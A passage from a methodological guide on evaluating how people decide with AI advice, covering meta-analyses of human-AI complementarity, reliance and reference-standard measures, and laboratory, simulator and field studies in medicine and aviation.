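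People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Both results can occur in the same experiment, as they do for Team 2.

The losses came in decision tasks, where participants chose among set options (g = −0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (g = 0.19). That gain might be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. When AI advises a nurse, judge or caseworker, the work is nearly always a decision task.

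How well people and AI did together also depended on which was better alone. When people were better, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research group had used the same interface on different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. When the task was identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

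These averages cover very different experiments, and a particular tool may do much better or worse. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair, because picking the better of two scores after seeing the results favours whichever score chance happened to raise.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their review for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026 this had given 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in the earlier review, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35), and both differences were similar in size to the earlier ones. Only 171 results could contribute to the second figure, because most experiments had not tested the AI alone. The team checked just 30 papers at each stage by hand.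 Still, almost none of the studies had been in the earlier review, so the similar results are good evidence that the pattern was not limited to older AI.

The update found better results in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This correlation may reflect other differences between the experiments, but it suggests testing AI that handles part of the task as well as AI that gives a second opinion.

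*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analyses the 2024 data, with more hopeful results. Participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10 of the 74 papers. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no such feedback, the person and AI together clearly performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to perform better (g = 0.3), although the interval included zero. No experiment had varied feedback directly, so this too is a correlation. If the effect is real, an evaluator who gives feedback after every test case will overestimate how well people use the tool in jobs where they rarely learn how a case turned out.

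Reviews limited to professionals reach similar conclusions. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviewed 44 articles on expert users and concluded that a person and an AI together outperform either alone only when both perform at similar, high levels. Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies, summarized in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI usually helped clinicians but that complementarity was rarer than expected. The gain over unaided professionals may also be modest. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that language model assistance improved diagnosis with an effect size of g = 0.20.

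Whether complementarity is the right test depends on whether the AI could act alone. When the law requires a human decision, the useful question is whether staff decide better with the AI than without it. If the AI could act alone, a team that scores below it needs some other justification, such as accountability or fewer catastrophic errors. Reporting scores for staff alone, the AI alone, and the two together lets readers make either comparison. These scores go out of date because a stronger model raises the score the team has to beat.

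### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People in Team 2 accept wrong advice half the time, which would usually be diagnosed as over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that this diagnosis mixes up two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

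Guo and colleagues compare the team with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever is more likely to be right. This ideal score is the benchmark. The baseline is the score from always following the better of the person and the AI, which is 85% in the example. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI, then calculate the best score anyone could reach at the team's level of reliance. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this best score. The discrimination loss is this best score minus the team's actual score, and it comes from failing to tell good advice from bad.

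The example has 250 disagreements. Team 1 follows the AI in 120 of them, making 90 good switches and 30 bad ones. If the team had followed the AI just as often, but only when the AI was right, it would have scored 92%. The ideal decision-maker, which we assume for now can always tell who is right, reaches 95%.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 86% | 84% |
| Share of disagreements in which people follow the AI | 48% | 56% |
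| Best score at that share | 92% | 94% |
| Reliance loss | 3 points | 1 point |
| Discrimination loss | 6 points | 10 points |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 60% of disagreements. Both teams therefore rely on it too little, though Team 2 is closer to the right level. Team 2's members need help recognising which advice to doubt, for example by learning what kinds of case the AI tends to get wrong. Telling them to be more sceptical would be the wrong remedy, because they already rely on the AI too little.

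Nobody can always tell who is right, so 95% is too high a benchmark. Suppose the only useful clue is image quality. In 150 of the disagreements the image is clear, and the AI is right in 120. In the other 100 the image is poor, and the person is right in 70. Following the AI on clear images and the person on poor ones scores 89%. Team 1 looks considerably better against this benchmark, because it has gained one of the four points available above the baseline, rather than one of ten with the 95% benchmark.

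Guo and colleagues re-analysed published experiments in this way. In one, participants with AI help did better on law-school admission questions than either the AI or unaided people. The original researchers had suggested that explanations didn't help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker scored only slightly above the AI alone, so participants could hardly have shown complementarity whatever they did. An evaluator who ran this calculation on pilot data would learn of such a problem before the main study.

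The method works with any scoring rule, so an evaluator can give a missed sepsis case ten times the weight of an unnecessary treatment. But it requires an unaided decision for every case. The benchmark is also hard to estimate when each case is unique, as with free text or a full medical record, because an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data will pick up chance patterns. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating a high and a low estimate, and grouping similar cases to get the low one.

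### When accuracy and time pull apart

Speed is easy to record with software but may reveal little, as an experiment on trauma care shows. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, recruited 35 surgeons, physicians and other clinicians from six US health systems. Each watched 12 short videos based on real cases of injured children and had to decide, with a countdown clock running, whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some videos, a display summarized the patient's signs as they came in. In others, it also gave a recommendation at the end, and the researchers had made a quarter of these recommendations wrong.

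With the summary and recommendation, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times those without AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The summary alone made no clear difference. Neither display changed how long people took, so measuring only time would have shown no benefit. The design may have hidden a change in speed, since the narration set the pace and participants gave most of their final answers while it was still running.

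In 103 of 306 decisions for which the system had a correct recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a trade-off for designers between early advice, which can still change a decision but rests on less information, and later advice, which may be more accurate but come too late. An evaluator should therefore log when the advice appeared and when the person decided, as well as the total time.

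Their counts also give rough values for the two reliance rates among professionals. When a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians corrected only 15 of 66 wrong answers, or 23%. When a wrong recommendation appeared, they kept 29 of 31 correct answers, or 94%. The advice can explain only part of the gain in accuracy, because answers in the AI condition were already more accurate before any recommendation appeared (64%) than answers given without AI (56%).

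The opposite result also occurs. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomized study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients' records for trials as accurately as people working alone, and in much less time. An evaluation that measured only accuracy would have found no benefit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found no overall time difference, but could pool only three studies. Two measures of quality can also give conflicting results. In the same paper, language models improved the quality of clinical documentation, but factual errors remained common, at roughly 26–36%.

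Saving time also doesn't necessarily make work easier. Evaluators usually measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task. Buschmeyer and colleagues found too few studies of experts' mental load to say whether AI reduces it. Gong and colleagues (2026) reviewed health-care studies that used validated workload questionnaires and found that software that writes up consultations was associated with lower workload and less burnout. However, there were few studies, and the users were volunteers who had adopted the software early.

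### The case against trust and reliance

Trust questionnaires are popular because they are quick, but they are a poor substitute for watching what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' stated reliance on the AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed it (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Following advice is also different from following it when it is right. In the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the group with explanations adopted more correct advice, yet average trust was almost identical in the two groups (4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale). People are also poor at judging whether a tool made them faster. Trust scores can still help explain why people don't use a tool.

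Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that evaluations of clinical AI depend too heavily on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they abbreviate to TRAP. They give four reasons.

1. **Reliance is often partial.** A doctor may adopt one part of a recommended treatment, or get an idea from it and do something else. A study that records only "accepted" or "rejected" has no place for this.
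2. **The AI may have a different role in the study than at work.** Participants typically review a case and then consider the AI's prediction with care. On the ward the same prediction might arrive as an alert, or after the doctor has already entered the order.
3. **The AI's task may be only part of the person's goal.** A wrong diagnosis from the AI counts as misleading in most experiments, but it might prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient.
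4. **The AI may be useful in ways nobody planned.** Clinicians may use an explanation to justify a decision to a colleague or to talk to a patient. The Thai nurses who hoped the eye screening results would convince sceptical doctors had a use of this kind in mind.

The trauma experiment offers some support for the third reason. One emergency physician found it useful when a recommendation differed from their own view, even if the recommendation was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think". A physician's impression cannot show whether such pauses help patients.

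Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep these measures. They accept that calibrated trust is essential when an opaque, error-prone system performs a task that lives depend on, and they recommend making experiments more like the actual work. For example, radiologists could write a free-text diagnosis, as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting the AI's.

The objection is much stronger against reliance than against team performance. Reliance rates only make sense when the AI gives advice that a person can accept or reject, such as "refer this patient" or "recall this woman for a second scan". They work well for that kind of advice, and an evaluator who drops them will struggle to explain a disappointing result. They don't apply to a display that only summarizes information, like one of the two in the trauma experiment, but Mastrianni and colleagues could still score the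 decisions people made with that display. Performance remains a fair measure even when the advice is partial, unexpected or wrong in a helpful way, as long as the evaluator scores the person's decision and not its agreement with the AI's output.

### What counts as the right answer

Every measure of accuracy, reliance or complementarity depends on the reference standard. Laboratory tasks often have a clear one. For example, researchers know which hotel reviews are fake because they paid people to write them. High-stakes work seldom has a reference standard as good as this.

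Mastrianni and colleagues had to use two different standards in one experiment. For blood transfusion, two physicians independently reviewed each record and judged whether the child had needed blood. Checking whether the child had received it would have been unreliable, because doctors often transfuse patients unnecessarily and some patients die before blood arrives. The physicians disagreed on 4 of 28 cases, which the researchers dropped. For brain surgery, the standard was whether the child had received an operation, so a participant who disagreed with a mistaken surgeon would have counted as wrong. Dropping disputed cases is common and makes scoring easier, but staff may most want advice on those cases.

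Errors in the reference standard affect scores differently depending on their cause. If 5% of the answers in the 1,000-case example are wrong at random, everyone scores lower but the ranking stays the same. Team 1 scores about 82.4% instead of 86%, and the AI about 81.5% instead of 85%.

Errors in the reference standard that favour one side can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that, in 30 of the 100 cases where only the person is right, the standard wrongly matches the AI's answer. This could happen if the experts who supplied the answers had seen the AI's output, or had worked only from the records the AI used and missed what staff saw at the bedside. The AI's score rises from 85% to 88%, while the score for people alone falls from 80% to 77%. Team 1's score falls from 86% to 84.8% if it rejected the AI's advice as often in those 30 cases as in the other 70. Team 1 was more accurate than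 the AI but now appears less accurate. The evaluator would also record 21 sound decisions to reject wrong advice as failures to accept good advice.

Managers at a large US hospital faced this problem when they had to choose an AI tool. In a field study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed them evaluating five tools. All five had scored well against labels that qualified experts had supplied, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them in practice. The managers came to see that the labels were uncertain. In their daily work, experts dealt with that uncertainty through practices that a label could not capture. The tools' high accuracy scores had measured agreement with labels that the hospital's own specialists would not have treated as settled.

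An evaluator can check the reference standard before relying on any score. At least two experts should judge each case with the information the staff had, but without seeing the AI's advice or the participant's decision. If the experts often disagree, the reference standard is weak, and a difference of one or two points between the human-AI team and the AI alone means little. It is better to keep the disputed cases and report the results with and without them. For some cases, a later test or the patient's recovery can settle who was right, although patients who got that test may differ from those who did not.

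### Choosing one primary measure

An evaluator should choose one primary measure, which will decide whether the tool succeeded, before collecting any data, rather than collecting several and waiting to see which improves. With eight independent measures and a tool that has no effect, the chance that at least one measure shows a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level is about 34%.

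A workable rule is to choose as the primary measure the one closest to the end outcome that meets three conditions: the advice could plausibly change it, the evaluator can record it for nearly every case whatever the decision was, and the study has enough cases to estimate it precisely. If death or recovery meets these conditions, the evaluator should use it. Otherwise, the evaluator works back one step at a time from the outcome toward the advice until a measure meets them, usually the quality of the person's decision or what happened directly after it. Neither trust nor agreement with the AI should ever be the primary measure.

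Each supporting measure should guard against a particular way the primary measure could mislead. For the Thai eye clinics, the primary measure might be the share of patients with serious retinopathy who see a specialist within four weeks. A clinic could improve that figure by referring everyone, so the evaluator also counts unnecessary referrals. Longer appointments could cancel out the benefit, so the evaluator also records minutes per patient. Comparing patients over 60 with younger ones would show whether rejected images put older people at a disadvantage. If a simulator study comes first, the two reliance rates can show whether nurses follow good advice and reject bad advice. In most studies, evaluators can interpret at most about four supporting measures.

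The written plan should also state whether the comparison is with usual practice, the AI alone or both, how much weight each kind of error gets, the smallest improvement that would justify the tool's cost, and how to handle cases on which the experts disagree. In the eye clinics, experts would also have to grade the images of patients who were not referred, or at least a random sample of them. Otherwise the figures would leave out any patient whom both the nurse and the AI missed.

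## Laboratory and simulator studies, and where they mislead

In a laboratory study, people work through prepared cases with and without the AI's advice, and the evaluator compares their decisions. But participants know they are in a study and may treat the cases and the AI differently than they would at work.

### Three common designs

| Design | What participants do | What it is good for | What it tends to leave out |
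|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Read about a patient, family or defendant and record a decision | Testing many people on many cases at low cost | Gathering the information, colleagues, interruptions |
| Image reading | Read stored scans with and without AI | Tools that detect disease on images | The queue, the patient's history, earlier scans |
| Full simulator | Handle an event as it unfolds, using real equipment and a manikin or flight simulator | Time pressure and teamwork | Large numbers, since each session yields only a few decisions |

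In a typical image-reading study, each radiologist reads every image twice, once with AI and once without, with several weeks in between so that they forget the images. Half of them start with the AI, so that practice does not favour either condition. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, which makes small studies more informative. But if ten radiologists each read 200 images with AI, the 2,000 readings are not independent, because one careless radiologist affects 200 of them and one confusing image affects ten. An analysis that treats them as independent will produce a confidence interval that is too narrow.

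### Advice before or after a first judgment

The evaluator also has to decide whether participants see the advice along with the case or only after committing to an answer. Asking for an answer first provides the unaided decisions needed to calculate reliance rates, but it can also make people better at using the advice. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the recommendation. Anyone whose answer differed from the AI's then had a reason to think about why.

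Suppose a hospital's software shows its risk score as soon as a nurse opens the chart. A laboratory test that asks for the nurse's own judgment first will probably make the software look more useful than it will be on the ward. The hospital could build the same step into the software, but staff may not accept it. In the doctoral thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2025) notes that such measures can reduce over-reliance but that users dislike them. On a busy ward, some staff would probably enter anything to get to the advice.

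The safest approach is to show participants the AI's advice at the same point in the task as users will see it in practice. An evaluator who also needs reliance rates can randomly assign participants to three groups: one without AI, one that sees the advice immediately, and one that makes an initial decision before seeing it. Comparing the last two groups shows how much deciding first changes the results.

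### What the laboratory does well

In a laboratory study, evaluators can choose cases whose right answer they know, such as scans from patients whose later biopsy settled the diagnosis. They can also give every participant the same cases. On a ward, the most experienced doctors often treat the sickest patients, so a simple comparison of their results with those of junior colleagues would be unfair.

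The laboratory's greatest advantage is that evaluators can control the AI's errors. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who works through 20 cases will see one error on average, which is too few to learn how that person handles errors. In the laboratory, an evaluator can make the advice wrong in five of the 20 cases and choose the kind of error.

The overall score needs correcting if the advice is wrong more often in the study than in real use. Suppose that participants are right in 85% of cases when the advice is right and in 45% when it is wrong. If the advice is wrong in a quarter of the study's cases, they score 75% overall. If the real tool is wrong in only 5% of cases, the same behaviour would give 83%. This correction assumes that people treat the advice in the same way however often it is wrong. That is doubtful, because people who have just caught several errors will look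 harder for more. Evaluators should report the results for right and wrong advice separately, and treat the corrected total as an estimate.

Evaluators can vary the difficulty of the cases too. In one of Zhang's experiments, 200 people used AI advice to guess someone's profession from a short biography. When the biographies were easy, explanations of the advice reduced over-reliance on it. The explanations helped less as the biographies got harder, and may have increased over-reliance on the hardest ones. A test with only easy cases would have made the explanations look like a good safeguard.

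### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods at Ohio State University have developed Joint Activity Testing, a method that controls the quality of the AI and measures how people and AI perform together when the AI does well, moderately and badly. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes their largest study, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases.

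According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), every case came with a display of the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions:

- no AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data on the display
- both the prediction and the annotations

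Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the rest. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

Performance can fall by more than 100% because the score measures how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases, and it can drop below zero. Suppose that nurses without AI give emergency patients an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. If good predictions widen the gap to 4.8 points, performance has improved by 60%. If misleading predictions reduce the gap to zero, nurses can no longer tell the two groups apart, and performance is 100% worse. If nurses instead give the emergencies a 5 and the others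 a 5.6, they are more concerned about the wrong patients, so the gap is −0.6 points and performance is 120% worse.

The misleading predictions did so much damage partly because the algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. Participants gave up correct judgments, even though this situation is in theory ideal for complementarity, since each side could correct the other. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong.

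Adding the annotations to a prediction did not significantly change the results, and the annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which in Rayo's words "swept everything else away". Researchers using a written case that gave the same percentage in a sentence might well have missed this effect, because part of it may come from how the display looks.

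An average would have hidden the collapse. If a tool's predictions were as good as the best ones in 95% of cases and as bad as the worst ones in 5%, the average gain would still be about 50%. This is a reason to report the bad cases separately, but the collapse alone does not show that the tool is harmful overall. To judge that, an evaluator needs to know how often such predictions occur on real patients. With only ten cases, the results at either extreme may also depend on one or two unusual patients.

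Morey and colleagues draw two minimum requirements from the study, which Ohio State TDAI's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) summarizes. Evaluators should test people and AI together, and do so across the full range from strong to weak AI performance. Both requirements seem right to us for any tool whose errors could kill someone.

### Students standing in for experts

The students in the study, mostly undergraduates, took part through a course activity. Researchers often use students or members of the public because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. Buçinca and colleagues paid online participants $2 or $5 for about ten minutes, while airline pilots in a later study each received €150 for 90 minutes.

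Studies of novices can make decision support look more harmful or more helpful than it would be for professionals. Novices may follow bad advice because they have no firm opinion of their own, or they may gain more from good advice because they have more to learn. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, professionals kept nearly all their correct answers when they saw a wrong recommendation. That looks much better than the sharp drop in the nursing students' performance, but the two designs differ too much for a direct comparison, since the trauma clinicians had already answered before they saw the recommendation.

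Morey and colleagues accounted for differences in clinical experience in their analysis, and they argue that experience does not reliably predict who recovers from an AI's mistakes. Rayo also points out that nursing students are future users of such tools. But 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether nurses behave like students. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average for 12 nurses has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, compared with 0.2 points for 450 students. An evaluator can use students to try out the cases and the display, but should then recruit enough professionals to report their results separately.

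### The disappointment of mammography software

In the late 1990s, American hospitals began to use computer-aided detection for mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast cancer screening. The software, which predates deep learning, marked suspicious areas for a radiologist to check. In an early study, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) examined 115 cancers that had been visible on an earlier mammogram and that a panel of radiologists judged to have warranted a recall. The software marked 89 of them (77%). The researchers concluded that it could prevent most such misses, but this assumes that radiologists would act on every correct mark.

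Routine practice looked different. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 US facilities, seven of which adopted the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Neither study assigned the software at random, so the facilities and radiologists that used it may have differed in other ways. Still, a large benefit would have been hard to miss. (Newer software has since done better in a randomized trial.)

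#### Unrealistic frequency of positive cases

Laboratory test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic sees, because otherwise the study would need an enormous number of images. Suppose software marks 90% of cancers and also puts two false marks on each woman's images.

| | Test set | Screening clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Women with cancer | 500 | 5 |
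| Correct marks | 450 | 4.5 |
| False marks | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| False marks for each correct one | about 4 | about 440 |

The software is the same in both columns, but the radiologist's job differs. In the test set, every mark deserves a careful look. In the clinic, a radiologist who dismisses every mark will almost always be right, and one who takes the marks seriously will recall many healthy women. The results from Fenton and colleagues suggest that at least some radiologists did take them seriously.

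A fully realistic test is rarely feasible, since 100 cancers at this frequency would require images from 20,000 women. An evaluator can use a test set with many cancers to measure sensitivity, then add a long block of almost entirely normal images to see whether people still check the marks. Participants should not know how many positive cases to expect. The report should also give false alarms at the frequency expected in real use, as in the table.

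#### No consequences

A radiologist who misses a cancer at work may harm the patient and face a lawsuit, while a needless recall frightens a healthy woman. Neither mistake has these consequences in the laboratory, so participants may take less care or become more willing to call an image suspicious, and the change may differ from one participant to another.

Gur and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, measured the combined effect of such differences between the laboratory and the clinic. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had originally read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and had differed less from each other. An evaluator might have expected the opposite, because a laboratory is quiet and nobody is waiting for the results.

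A study that makes unaided radiologists look worse than they are can exaggerate the benefit of AI, because it leaves the software more errors to correct. Gur and colleagues compared laboratory and clinical readings of the same images, so the choice of images cannot explain the difference in performance, but their comparison cannot show which feature of the laboratory caused it.

Evaluators can make mistakes matter a little by paying participants for accuracy and deducting more for the more harmful kind of error. A better check, used by Gur and colleagues, is to take cases from the participants' own workplace and compare each person's laboratory decision with the one they made at the time.

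#### Missing context

Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones, because a change over time is often more informative than a shape in a single image. If a test set leaves out the earlier images, radiologists lose one of their main advantages over the software. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that test results matched actual clinical reporting reasonably well when radiologists had the earlier images. This match was for the group's performance, so it does not show that a test can identify which individual radiologists need help.

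This result suggests that evaluators can partly correct the laboratory effect. The field notes should already list what staff look at and whom they ask. Evaluators should report anything on that list that cannot go into the case file, such as how a patient looks, as an advantage the person has lost in the laboratory.

### When the test makes people pay attention to the AI

In some studies, participants do a proxy task instead of the job itself. They answer questions about the AI, for example by predicting what it will decide. Researchers use these tasks to test whether an explanation is understandable. But the tasks force participants to study the explanation, which they may barely look at when making their own decisions.

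Buçinca and colleagues compared a proxy task with an actual task, using 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. It explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In the proxy task, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendations, with each kind of explanation in turn.

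| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy task** | | |
| Share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| **Actual task** | | |
| Share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 81% or less* | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

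\* The exact figure was 78%, which did not differ significantly from the 81% for the list of ingredients.

Buçinca and colleagues found that people preferred the similar meals after the proxy task but the ingredients after the actual task. A designer who followed the preferences from the actual task would therefore have chosen the explanation that left people worse at catching the AI's errors. The preferences from the proxy task happened to favor the better explanation for catching errors, but people's scores on that task were identical for both explanations.

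The AI also helped people in the actual task. They were right in 46% of cases without it, 68% with its recommendations alone and 74% with both recommendations and explanations. Even so, they did no better than the AI would have done alone. The participants were online workers judging pictures of food, so the figures are weak evidence of how nurses or judges would perform. The reversal is still a good reason not to choose a clinical tool by asking people which version they like.

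Thinking aloud may force attention in a similar way. When 11 people did the actual task while describing their thoughts, eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made people study them more closely. But the 11 were mostly graduate students, so they may have had different preferences from the online workers.

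To avoid forcing participants to pay attention to the AI, evaluators should ask them to make good decisions and leave them free to ignore it. Software can record whether they open an explanation. Evaluators should run think-aloud sessions with a separate group, so that thinking aloud does not affect the main results.

### Short exposure

Most laboratory participants use a tool for an hour or less, so they are still curious about it and have not formed the habits they would form at work. Zhang describes an experiment in which 47 people judged 50 biographies with AI advice. One group judged them all in a single session, and the other in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart. In both groups, people decided faster, agreed with the AI more and accepted more wrong advice as they went on.

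A short test may underestimate over-reliance on AI. Evaluators can place AI errors both early and late in the series and compare how participants handle them, varying which cases come late so that case difficulty does not explain the difference. They can also invite participants back a few weeks later, but only a study at work can cover months of daily use.

### Anaesthetic teams in a crisis

Simulators restore much of the context that written cases remove, including colleagues. *How a Clinical Decision Support System Changed the Diagnosis Process* (Wolf, Grundgeiger and colleagues, 2025) studied 14 teams in a German teaching hospital, each with an anaesthetist and an anaesthetic nurse. The patient was a manikin, and actors played the surgeons. Two minutes in, the patient began to show signs of malignant hyperthermia, a rare and life-threatening reaction to certain anaesthetic drugs.

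Half of the teams, chosen at random, had a touchscreen above the patient. When a team entered a suspected diagnosis, the screen showed the typical symptoms, which of them the patient had, and six alternative diagnoses. The software was a prototype, and a researcher in the next room updated the symptoms by hand to match the manikin.

The researchers expected the system to speed up diagnosis. Teams with it took an average of 545 seconds to order the drug that treats the condition, and teams without it took 519. We can learn very little from this difference because each group had only seven teams. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about four minutes faster with the system to five minutes slower. Nurses with the system reported a significantly lower workload (7.7 compared with 10.7), while the difference for anaesthetists could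 be due to chance.

The recordings were much more informative. The researchers filmed each session with three cameras and picked five moments that occurred in most sessions, such as interpreting a blood test. They transcribed what people said in those moments, along with their pauses, gestures and gaze. Anaesthetists and researchers then watched the clips together and compared teams with and without the system.

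Without the system, the anaesthetist often phoned a senior physician to justify a diagnosis they had already reached, while the nurse listened to one side of the call. With the system, the nurse and the anaesthetist usually went through the symptoms together on the screen. When one anaesthetist hesitated between two diagnoses, the nurse counted the confirmed symptoms aloud until the anaesthetist committed to one. All the teams with the system ordered the blood test needed for a reliable diagnosis, but some teams without the system did not.

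The recordings also revealed a possible harm. Teams without the system tended to settle on a tentative diagnosis early and quickly turned off the anaesthetic gas, which was causing the reaction. Teams with the system were so intent on getting the diagnosis right that they took this precaution later. The average time to diagnosis did not show this delay, and a written case would probably have missed it too, because it would have recorded people's diagnoses but not what they did in the meantime. Wolf and colleagues suggest showing harmless precautions next to the symptoms.

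We do not know whether the delay would have hurt a real patient. Each team used the system once, in one kind of crisis. The symptoms on the screen matched the manikin's condition, so the study cannot show how teams would cope with a system that was wrong.

### Pilots choosing where to land

Aviation evaluators currently have little choice but to use simulators. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) note in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that AI for cockpits and air traffic control is still in research rather than live operation.

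Zhang studies diversions, in which a flight has to land somewhere other than its destination. In an early study, eight professional pilots discussed two clickable prototypes. They explained that the decision starts long before anything goes wrong, because pilots constantly keep a backup plan in mind. Their comments suggested a tool that would help during normal flight.

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, then tested four versions of a tablet tool with 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot used one version:

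- **Recommendations:** once an emergency began, the tool ranked the nearby airports and recommended up to three.
- **Continuous hints:** the tool highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, from normal flight onwards and never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** the tool gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.
- **No AI:** the tool showed the same airport data without hints or recommendations.

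Every pilot faced the same three events. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva, and the tool recommended Paris, which the researchers expected pilots to accept. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, and the tool recommended Casablanca, although pilots in a preparatory focus group had preferred to stay in Europe. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport, and the tool recommended nearby Hanover but did not account for the other aircraft that would also divert there.

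The third event tested over-reliance. Zhang reports that significantly more pilots chose Hanover with recommendations than with no AI. Pilots with continuous hints, alone or combined with recommendations, were less likely to choose it than those with recommendations only, but still more likely than those with no AI. Recommendations alone did not make decisions faster than hints alone, because pilots used the time they saved to check the recommendation. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of help decided faster. They had already prepared a plan during normal flight, and the recommendation confirmed it.

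A written case would have started with the emergency, so it could not have shown this preparation. It would also have made the hints look less useful than they were.

The result for Hanover depends on a debatable reference standard. Four pilots in the focus group had raised the traffic problem, and a similar real closure had once filled Hanover airport. But pilots who asked what their airline wanted learned that it would prefer Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf, so choosing Hanover was not clearly a mistake. The pilots also thought aloud, which may have made them more careful and affected their decision times.

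The simulator may also have made the continuous hints seem more useful than they would be on real flights. Each event began only a few minutes after the start, and pilots knew that something was about to happen, so they had good reason to study the screen. On a real route, a pilot might see the same hints on hundreds of uneventful flights before needing them once.

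## Silent running, first live use and continuing monitoring

Silent running hides the AI's output from the people making the decisions, so evaluators can test the tool before its advice affects anyone. Unlike a simulator, silent running can show how often the tool will interrupt people on an ordinary day and whether the data it needs will arrive in time. Researchers also call it a silent trial or a shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*).

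### Running the AI without showing it

1. **Connect the AI to live data.** The tool should receive what it would receive in real use, including late laboratory results and blank fields. The evaluator fixes the version so that nobody changes the model halfway through.
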